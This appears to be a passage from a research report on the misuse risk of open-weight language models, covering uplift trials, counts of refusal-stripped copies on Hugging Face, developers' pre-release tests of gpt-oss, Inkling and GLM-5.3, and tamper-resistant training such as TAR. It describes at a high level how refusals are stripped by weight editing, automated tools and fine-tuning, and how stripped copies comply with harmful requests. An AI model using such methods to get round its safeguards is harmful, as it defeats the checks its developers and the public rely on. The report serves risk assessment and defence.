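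The contrast between the two trials suggests that answering questions is a much smaller part of laboratory work than benchmarks imply. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things.

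The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory also involved hands-on laboratory work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a safe procedure lasting about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 and the internet finished it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still have fallen in its group by chance about one time in four. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to obscure any difference between the groups.

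### Comparisons that nobody seems to have made

The grid sorts these trials by the model people used and what the researchers compared it with. Most of the trials tested closed models, so those models have their own rows. "None found" means a limited search found no trial, although a developer may have run one.

| Model people used | Internet only | Intact copy of the same model | Older open model, refusals removed | Closed model |
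|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or unnamed model, ordinary version | Mouton and colleagues; OpenAI (students); Romero-Severson and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Not applicable | None found | None found |
| Closed model, refusals or filters off | OpenAI (biologists); Hong and colleagues | None found | None found | None found |
| Intact open-weight model | None found | Not applicable | None found | None found |
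| Refusal-stripped open-weight model | None found | Gopal and colleagues, not randomised | None found | None found |
| Capability-tuned open-weight model | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The most important missing study is a randomised trial that compares a refusal-stripped open model with both the internet alone and a closed model. A determined misuser who can't get an open model would probably try a closed one, with its filters and account bans in place. If the stripped-model group did better than the internet-only group but no better than the closed-model group, the release would add little for anyone who can already use the closed model. If it did better than both, its lead over the closed-model group would show how much the release adds for such people. A fourth group with an older stripped model would show how much of that gain was already available.

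Hong's trial can partly substitute for the missing trial, because the models' outer classifiers were turned off and the tasks did not require anyone to state a harmful purpose. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so by early 2026 they had probably matched the general ability of the closed models Hong used, though not necessarily their ability in biology. But turning off the classifiers does not remove refusals from the weights, and a participant with an open model would also have to run it or find someone who does.

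Researchers can learn less about refusals from harmless tasks, because a model with its safeguards intact may help with them as readily as one whose safeguards have been removed. Tasks that do trigger refusals expose participants to dangerous information. Partly for this reason, OpenAI limited its trial to 100 people. It also checked their criminal records and supervised the biologists in person.

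These trials also need many participants. Suppose 6.6% of people complete a task with only the internet, as in Hong's trial, and the stripped model doubles this to 13.2%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to detect the difference 80% of the time. Four groups would require nearly 1,300 people, more than eight times as many as Hong recruited, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks. A task with a higher success rate would need fewer people, but it might be less like the hard parts of a real project.

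### What a null result shows

A null result means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. It is more reassuring when the trial has more power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size.

Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

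RAND's trial was also too small to detect small differences. Its 12 teams were enough to detect a difference of about one point on the nine-point scale. Mouton and colleagues estimate that confirming a difference as small as the 0.22 points they observed would take a sample ten times as large.

Romero-Severson advises choosing a task that few people can do without AI, which avoids trials where most participants succeed even without it. But in Hong's trial, hardly anyone in either group finished, which left too few successes to compare. Scoring intermediate steps helps, and Hong and colleagues found their most consistent signs of uplift there. However, a novice who gets halfway through a dangerous project has not yet made anything dangerous, so these gains matter only if some of those people eventually finish.

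#### Which mistake costs more

Standard statistical tests limit how often researchers report an effect that doesn't exist. OpenAI argues that missing a real effect can be much worse when the model might help someone build a weapon. The argument is stronger for open weights, because a developer cannot take them back if a larger trial later finds the effect.

But if researchers loosen the test by measuring many outcomes and accepting weak evidence, they will find some apparent uplift for almost any model. Hong's trial did find a significant gain on one task, but only among participants who attended nearly every session. It makes more sense to report the largest effect that the data do not rule out. An assessor could then decide whether a 2.6-fold increase in success on a typical laboratory task would be acceptable, which is more useful than knowing that the p-value was above 0.05.

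#### Who took part

Results for novices may not apply to people with training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, so the same model might help them more. The larger gain among OpenAI's biologists fits this explanation, but those biologists also had the version that didn't refuse. Experts who want to cause harm are presumably rarer than novices who do, and they need less help, so a similar gain in test scores could change the risk by a different amount.

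Practice matters as well. Hong's participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check, so using the models more is not enough. A person who spends a year learning to use a model well could still get more from it than these volunteers did in eight weeks.

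#### How old the models are

RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and published its results in January 2024. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its paper came out six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because later models and added tools may help people more.

A trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish can't guide every release decision when several strong open models come out each year. Developers could use trials to calibrate cheaper tests. If Zhang's and Hong's groups had studied the same kind of problem, one on a computer and the other in a laboratory, researchers could estimate how much of a gain in test scores carries over to laboratory work. The two trials used different tasks and participants, so comparing them gives only a rough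 idea of that relationship, and newer models may change it.

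## Modified models in circulation

When assessors test a model with its refusals removed, they assume that someone intending misuse could get such a model. Researchers can largely check this, because people share most modified models on public sites, which often show download counts. The evidence for the assumption is strong for models small enough to run on a home computer and weaker for the largest models. It is of little use for estimating how much harm people do with either.

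### Where the counts come from

The best-known figures come from two press reports published in May 2026. One of them, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, by the American broadcaster NPR and carried by WXXI News, put the number of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. The figure covers only models modified by editing the weights directly, and seems to be NPR's own reading of the site's listings. NPR credits NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, only with the finding that copies made this way now outnumber copies made by other methods.

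*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation reprinted in the Irish Times, describes a free tool that automates the removal of refusals from models. The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, that users had downloaded those models 13 million times, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own claims, but the newspaper tested the tool's speed itself and removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

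Three research teams have made more systematic counts:

- For 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), an AI security company searched Hugging Face by keyword, crawled the pages of prolific uploaders and had GPT-5 sort the results.
- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also searched by keyword and added up downloads.
- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained a classifier to spot models without refusals from their descriptions, their parent models and their training data.

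| Source | What the count covers | Entries | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | Models with one method's label, May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Not given |
| The Irish Times | Models made with one tool, according to its author, May 2026 | Over 3,500 | 13 million |
| 10a Labs | Stripped models, copies, merged models and harmful datasets, early March 2026 | 12,360 | Not given |
| Sokhansanj | Models matching keywords, September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
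| Lin and colleagues | Models without refusals, including some that never had any, July 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million (average × entries) |

#### Duplicates

Of the 12,360 entries that 10a Labs found, 8,164 were compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits in less memory. Another 3,471 were original models stripped of their safeguards. If NPR's 6,000 entries had the same mix, they would represent about 1,700 separately stripped models.

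The same data allow a rough check of the tool author's figure of 3,500. Producers made about 89 original stripped models a month before the tool appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, and the tool accounted for a little over half of the later ones. At that rate it would have produced about 1,200 originals by May 2026. Adding compressed copies, at the collection's average of 2.4 per original, brings the total to about 4,000. The author's figure is plausible if he counted copies, but looks about three times too high as a number of separately stripped models.

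#### Downloads

The 13 million downloads of models made with the tool are a small share of open-model downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that about 1,500 prominent open language models had over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, so the tool's output is equivalent to about 0.4% of that total. Sokhansanj similarly compares the 43.1 million downloads of all the modified models in his dataset with the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

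Lin and colleagues' total is four times larger mainly because they counted different things. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, which published them without safety moderation. These seven account for about 73 million downloads, two-fifths of the total. Nobody had to remove safeguards from them, so their downloads are poor evidence of how many people want models with safeguards removed. They do show that people who want to misuse a model have for years been able to choose from some that don't refuse requests.

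### Whether a labelled copy works

A model whose website label says its refusals have been removed may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to a sample of modified models and the models they were made from. Direct editing raised the share of requests answered from 12.5% to 68.0%, and training on harmful or refusal-free data raised it from 20.6% to 77.6%. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some answers may have been useless.

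A typical published copy still refuses a fifth to a third of harmful requests, whereas most of the larger models that FAR.AI edited itself complied with nearly all of them. These refusals are only a minor obstacle to a determined person, who can repeat the request or try another copy. One model in Sokhansanj's test complied with nearly every request.

### Skill, hardware and time

Before late 2025, removing refusals from a language model required a working knowledge of how models represent them. An automated tool then eliminated most of that requirement, and 10a Labs found that the number of accounts publishing original stripped models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 after the tool appeared. One account used it on models from 72 families in 79 days. That pace makes the 90-minute claim for Gemma 4 believable, and an assessor can reasonably assume that a stripped copy of a popular small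 model will exist within days of release.

Running a modified model takes more hardware than finding one. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now strip a model's safeguards. Whether that laptop could also run the modified model depends on the model's size. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 4 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte. At half a byte per parameter, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, needs about 35 gigabytes, which requires an expensive home computer. GLM-5.2, with 750 billion, needs about 375 gigabytes.

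People who publish modified models mostly choose sizes that others can run. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion parameters, and 41% of the entries that 10a Labs counted had between 3 and 8 billion. The stripped models that an ordinary misuser can most easily obtain are therefore much smaller than the ones that worry governments. To measure the uplift for that misuser, the assessor should test a stripped model of a size the misuser can run, since results for the flagship would overstate it.

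#### The largest models

Refusals don't seem much harder to remove from larger models. Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between a modified model's size and its compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as ones with 70 billion. He tested only models small enough to run on consumer hardware. The evidence on larger models is mixed. FAR.AI failed to edit the largest Llama well, but Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals.

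Few individuals can run a stripped copy of a model that large, but they may not need to. SC Media, a security trade publication, relayed a TechCrunch report that a company now sells browser access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3. In October 2025, Sokhansanj had found only one stripped model among 529 on a major marketplace for hosted AI. If services like this last, customers will be able to use large stripped models without the hardware or skill to run them.

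A hosted service also puts an operator back between the user and the model, and that operator could keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. The company in TechCrunch's report lets customers set up their own moderation and says it is working on preventing violence, but it had not introduced robust identity checks. A misuser who fears detection might still prefer to run a weaker model at home.

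#### What developers build on

Applications give some idea of which stripped models people use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to a model without refusals. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated removal tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to the growing convenience of software that downloads and runs compressed models.

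30% of the projects use one family of models with their safeguards removed, largely because it is easy to install. One developer had built two hacking tools on a derivative of Mixtral, an open model from 2023. For developers like this one, a newer model with its safeguards removed adds nothing until they switch to it.

The supply of modified models also affects the choice of comparator. For popular model families up to about 70 billion parameters, the thousands of published copies are good evidence that misusers can get a rival model with its safeguards removed. The largest models need a case-by-case check, because a stripped copy isn't a real alternative for most people if they can't afford to run it and no service hosts it.

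### Documented harm

The clearest harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* repeats the finding, but Casper helped write it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

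Modified image models are also used to make fake intimate images of real people, a harm for which Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk. Fine-tuning a model to depict a particular person adds a capability, so the result is closer to a capability-tuned version than to a refusal-stripped one. An assessor who tested an image model only with its filters removed would therefore miss part of the danger.

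Sokhansanj argues that image models are so common in home use partly because they tend to have far fewer parameters than language models, so people can modify and run them on cheaper machines. The same machines can now handle small language models, but less harm from those models has been documented.

The strongest case involving text models is a commercial erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues traced it to two open models without refusals, which the operator had renamed. They cite a report that the service offered role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The operator prohibited such prompts and began removing them, but some users got around the ban. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used models without refusals. Of these, 71% also offered closed models or open models with refusals, but the services' pages do not show which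 model produced the worst material.

Evidence that modified models are used for crime and terrorism is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended a tool for removing safeguards to another who wanted help making scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without refusals on three underground forums. Some advertised services that sellers claimed ran on GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model that was never trained to refuse requests. These cases show that people with harmful aims want such models, but not that a language model with its safeguards removed has made an attack succeed.

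Counts of malicious software depend heavily on who classifies it. 10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 GitHub projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 projects by hand and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. They considered most of the rest benign. The 10a Labs sample is newer and larger, but nobody checked its automated classifications against human judgement. Both figures are based on what projects appear to be for, not how much they are used, and a malware generator on GitHub may have no users.

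### Reading the figures

Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and a person who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each day may download it each time. But Sokhansanj couldn't get download figures for 837 of his 8,608 entries, and the counts leave out copies that people share privately. One download can also supply a service with thousands of customers, as the role-play site shows.

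The search terms cause further errors. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay", which would catch fiction-writing models whose makers had no particular interest in removing refusals. 10a Labs rejected 30% of its search results as irrelevant but did not measure how often the classifier was wrong. 10a Labs also left out other hosting sites, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to five other platforms.

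Many people have lawful reasons to want fewer refusals. Users complain that chatbots decline harmless requests, security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and police might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist plot. Of the models Lin and colleagues identified, about 30% had descriptions that mentioned sexual role-play, and fewer than 4% had descriptions that mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Much of the sexual role-play is probably legal fiction for adults, although the child abuse cases show that some of it isn't. The removal tool's author told NPR that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable to ask.

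These counts don't measure how people use the models in private. The developer of a closed model can look for misuse in its own records, but investigators usually learn that an open model was misused only when a user boasts, sells something or gets caught. Both the scarcity of confirmed cases involving language models with their safeguards removed and the 13 million downloads are therefore weak evidence of how common misuse is.

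## What developers assessed before releasing weights

Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation, so a developer publishing weights can expect people to modify them too. In 2024, the usual evidence in release documents was how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that the reports on two open model families of that year, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm this way. They call refusal rates a useful signal with a key flaw, since the rates describe only the model as released.

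Judged only by refusal rates, the smallest and largest Llama models in FAR.AI's tests would have seemed about equally safe, although the largest knew far more about dangerous biology.

### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-120b, testing modified copies as well as the published model. Wallace and colleagues present the results as part of the basis for the release decision, which was also based on threat models and the available safeguards.

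The study used the closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level in biology, as a stand-in for an absolute limit. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The study also compared the model with open rivals to measure marginal risk. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little about the model after publishing the weights. That reasoning is questionable because a developer that can't intervene later also can't correct a mistaken estimate of marginal risk, which seems a reason to rely more on the absolute limit.

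The tests left out the smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, which is easier to run at home, though the larger model was the right choice for estimating the worst that anyone could do. OpenAI also did not test for self-improvement, the third danger its policy tracks, because it thought the model was far from the High level and that extra training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before the study was published but after the researchers had finished the SecureBio tests, so those tests include neither model. Omitting them could only make gpt-oss look riskier, since a stronger rival would have reduced its lead.

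### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and put the full weights on Hugging Face. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focused on letting customers adapt its models rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company previewed a lighter model, Inkling-Small, at the same time but held back its weights until it had tested them, and released them on 30 July.

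Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test: internal evaluations, outside testing and a fine-tuning study.

The internal evaluations of the Inkling models had three parts. The first tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second gave the models harmful requests, including in settings where they could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. In all three, the models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

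Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI, which had built the Safety Gap Toolkit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

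#### What the fine-tuning study assessed

Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study tested modified versions of Inkling, but the company's descriptions leave some doubt about which ones. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the study aimed to elicit worst-case capabilities, which would normally involve training the model to be better at a dangerous task. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which accompanies the weights, mentions only "refusal-suppressed variants" tested on weapons and hacking. If the study tested only these variants, it would show what an ordinary misuser could get from Inkling but much less about what a well-funded group could.

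The model card gives no scores for these variants and does not state whether the company removed refusals from the rival models it used for comparison. If the company left them intact, the comparison would have exaggerated the risk that Inkling added, which would make a finding of no added risk more reliable.

The card publishes refusal scores for the intact Inkling model beside those of five open and three closed rivals. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, all nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, another safety benchmark, they ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 96.0% for the closed model Claude Fable 5. Inkling scored 78.0%, narrowly the best of the open models. Judged by StrongREJECT alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro would seem as well protected as Claude Fable 5. So even for the intact release, the refusal rate depends heavily on the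 test used.

#### Why matching existing models was "not sufficient"

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Its baseline was therefore other open models, not web search or closed models. For loss of control, however, the company compared Inkling with public frontier models and found Inkling materially less capable.

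General benchmarks make the conclusion plausible. GLM-5.2, which people could already download, beat Inkling on graduate-level science questions (89.5% against 87.2%) and by much more on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work (82.7% against 63.8%). These benchmarks don't measure dangerous skills, but someone who wanted help with hacking and could run either model would have had little reason to switch to Inkling.

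Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability important but "not sufficient", a qualification missing from the gpt-oss study. It also considered whether Inkling could make existing harmful capability easier to use because the model accepts images and audio, is easy to customise, or is more accessible.

Inkling-Small slightly outscored the larger Inkling on the science questions (89.5%) and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (80.2% against 77.6%). In compressed form it needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 600 for Inkling, so many more organisations could run it. Comparing only their test scores would make the two releases look nearly the same, despite this difference in accessibility.

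Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same types of test and reaches the same conclusion, which its figures mostly support. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size, scored the same on a general index of ability, so people who could run Inkling-Small probably already had a similar option.

Both cards acknowledge that the models sometimes comply when a user frames a harmful request as role-play or asks indirectly. The company considers this normal for open-weight models and advises businesses to add a filter such as Llama Guard. A filter would help a business whose customers misuse the model but would not affect copies that people run privately.

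### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 sets out what developers should test before releasing a model and how the results should affect that decision. It covers only misuse and accidents involving models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. Thinking Machines had an outside organisation test for loss of control.

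Tse and colleagues' framework compares a model's capabilities, its setting and its likely misusers with society's resilience. A release is too risky when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no numbers or formula for this and recommend judging all four factors together.

They divide the people who might cause harm by what they can do to a model:

- Ordinary users don't modify weights. They rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
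- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model and build agents and other systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have private data, expertise, money and computing power comparable to those of a developer.

An open release reaches all four groups, and the developer can't choose which of them get access. Tse and colleagues therefore judge a model's capability by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's because their strongest actor is roughly a rival developer, while OpenAI assumed an attacker who couldn't have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

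Before training, the developer should estimate how large the safety gap will be at the model's planned size. Before release, it should simulate hostile modification, including malicious fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights, and give auditors full access to the model. According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. They consider worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary for an open release. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change, for example to the training data or the tools the model can use.

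#### Marginal-risk tiers

The framework then adjusts scrutiny according to how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at about the same level calls for standard evaluations and shared safety guidance. For one well below them, simplified evaluation and self-governance by companies and the open-model community are enough.

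The lowest tier covers models well below the frontier, which are outside the framework's stated scope, and its simplified evaluation might not include the worst-case testing that Tse and colleagues call necessary. The tiers also depend on a model having one position relative to the frontier, but a model may be ahead on one dangerous skill and far behind on another.

#### Three zones

The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone, risks are tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer restricts or stages the release. It might give access to vetted researchers first, approve downloads one by one, or offer the model through an API while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends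 the release.

The developer of a closed model can keep it in the yellow zone indefinitely by checking customers' identities and filtering what they ask. Publishing the weights removes those controls, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining risk then depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. They add that an attacker can even get the model to write the few harmful examples needed to undo that safety training. A developer that publishes the weights of a yellow-zone model has in effect moved it to the green zone, so it needs a reason to think that the risk has fallen.

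### GLM-5.3's staged release

Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, three months before the framework appeared, but withheld the weights at first because of the model's hacking ability. Vetted security partners tried the model in controlled settings before Z.ai gave wider access through an API. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) by the German AI news site KIberblick.

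In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that risk management for open models in China was maturing. The delay does look new, but the praise comes from the organisation that later wrote the framework with Z.ai.

#### What Z.ai tested

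Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports capability scores for the intact model, including three cybersecurity benchmarks, and compares it with open and closed rivals. It reports no safety tests, so it gives no refusal rate and no result for a copy with its refusals removed. The framework's description of the release mentions evaluation by vetted partners but no test of a modified copy, though Z.ai may have run one during the two weeks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the copy Anthropic altered after the release kept most of the model's normal abilities.

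The table gives some of the figures Z.ai announced, which nobody had independently verified at the time. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and the other two test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks completed in 2 hours / 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 / 130 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 / 39 |
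| Kimi K3 (open) | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 / 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 / 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 / 293 |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 would be as good as or slightly better than the best closed models at finding flaws, and much worse at exploiting them. The framework's tiers would call for the heaviest scrutiny on one test and lighter scrutiny on the others, and they include no rule for choosing between the two levels.

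The comparison with open rivals is clearer. GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and completed almost three times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours. Speed explains some of the ExploitGym lead, because the time limits favour fast models and Z.ai assumed in its calculation that GLM-5.3 writes nearly three times as fast as Kimi K3. At that rate, Kimi K3 would produce about as much text in six hours as GLM-5.3 does in two. Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two, so speed doesn't explain the whole lead.

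Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling on marginal risk over existing open models. GLM-5.3 would have failed that test, so its release would have needed another justification, such as the benefit to defenders, which Z.ai did emphasise. The release also raised the baseline for later models. From 28 August, a developer could publish a model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability and truthfully report no added risk over open models, which is an example of the cumulative problem with marginal-risk assessment.

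GLM-5.3 also shows how much a developer's further training can improve a model. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to its later training, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score. If a well-resourced actor has means comparable to a developer's, then by the framework's standard GLM-5.2 was much more capable than its published scores suggested. OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but the two cases differ in the model, the method and probably the budget. An assessor can't assume from the gpt-oss result alone that further training adds little.

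#### What the two weeks could achieve

Z.ai said it used the delay for safety evaluations and stronger safeguards. Baptista and Chen list three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor what the model is doing, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The screening and monitoring systems run on Z.ai's machines and protect its hosted service. The same applies to the "trusted access" programme, which was to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

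The two-week delay was more useful as a head start for defenders. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) relays Z.ai's claim to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. But two weeks is little time to fix them, since the median flaw in the disclosure programme described earlier took more than three months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's approach as temporary guardrails, in contrast to the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

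One control remained after the delay. The licence requires some companies that host the model for others to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue is above a set level. This could cover a commercial host that removes the refusals and sells access, if the host is big enough and follows the licence. It doesn't affect a group running its own copy, for which the main obstacle is hardware. KIberblick puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes. The lighter GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, came out under the permissive MIT licence.

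### The release assessments compared

The table covers what the developers reported testing themselves or through outside partners. "Intact" for GLM-5.3 refers to the scores on its model card.

| Release | Assessed version | Comparator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Intact, refusal-stripped and capability-tuned | Three open rivals without extra tuning; o3, in a version without refusals for biology | Published the weights, judging the marginal risk small |
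| Inkling, July 2026 | Intact and refusal-stripped | Existing open models; public frontier models for loss of control | Published the weights at launch, judging that they added no material risk |
| Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Intact and refusal-stripped | Existing open models; public frontier models for loss of control | Previewed the model, then published the weights about two weeks later on the same grounds |
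| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Intact, for capability only | GLM-5.2, other open models and closed models | Gave vetted partners access first, then published the weights two weeks later |

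## Experiments on safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

OpenAI and Thinking Machines suppressed their models' refusals before publishing the weights because they expected other people to do the same. Some researchers are trying to make safeguards much harder to remove. One approach is to train a finished model so that further training fails to restore a dangerous skill. Another is to leave dangerous material out of the model's original training data.

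Neither approach can make removal impossible, so the value of each depends on how much work it adds to removal, whom that extra work would deter, and which dangers it covers. Experimenters usually measure the work in steps, examples or tokens. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples, and a token is a word or part of a word. At 16 examples per step, one pass through 100 examples takes about six steps, and 10,000 steps process 160,000 examples.

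### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The method attacks a model during training so that it learns to withstand later attacks. They applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, first scrambling the model's internal handling of text about a dangerous subject. This safeguard alone works only until someone fine-tunes the model. They then simulated a fine-tuning attack of up to 64 steps, measured how much dangerous knowledge it recovered, and adjusted the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less. They repeated this cycle 750 times.

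Roughly, the training tries to minimise this quantity:

4 × (confidence about dangerous text after a simulated attack) + (damage to harmless abilities)

Tamirisa and colleagues aimed to keep the model as uncertain as possible about the dangerous subject even after the attack. Training it this way blocked all 64 steps of the attack, whereas maximising the attacker's training error taught the model to block only the first few.

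The weight of 4 controls how much training prioritizes resistance to attacks relative to usefulness. Lowering it to 1 raised the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised accuracy on dangerous biology questions after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

The researchers tested the finished models against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice test FAR.AI used, on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives average scores after the attacks, including those of the best rival method.

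| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks | Best rival after attacks | General accuracy without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Biology is the most demanding of these tests, because the unprotected model scored much higher on it than on chemistry or cybersecurity. TAR did far better on biology than the competing methods, which had almost no protection left after the attacks.

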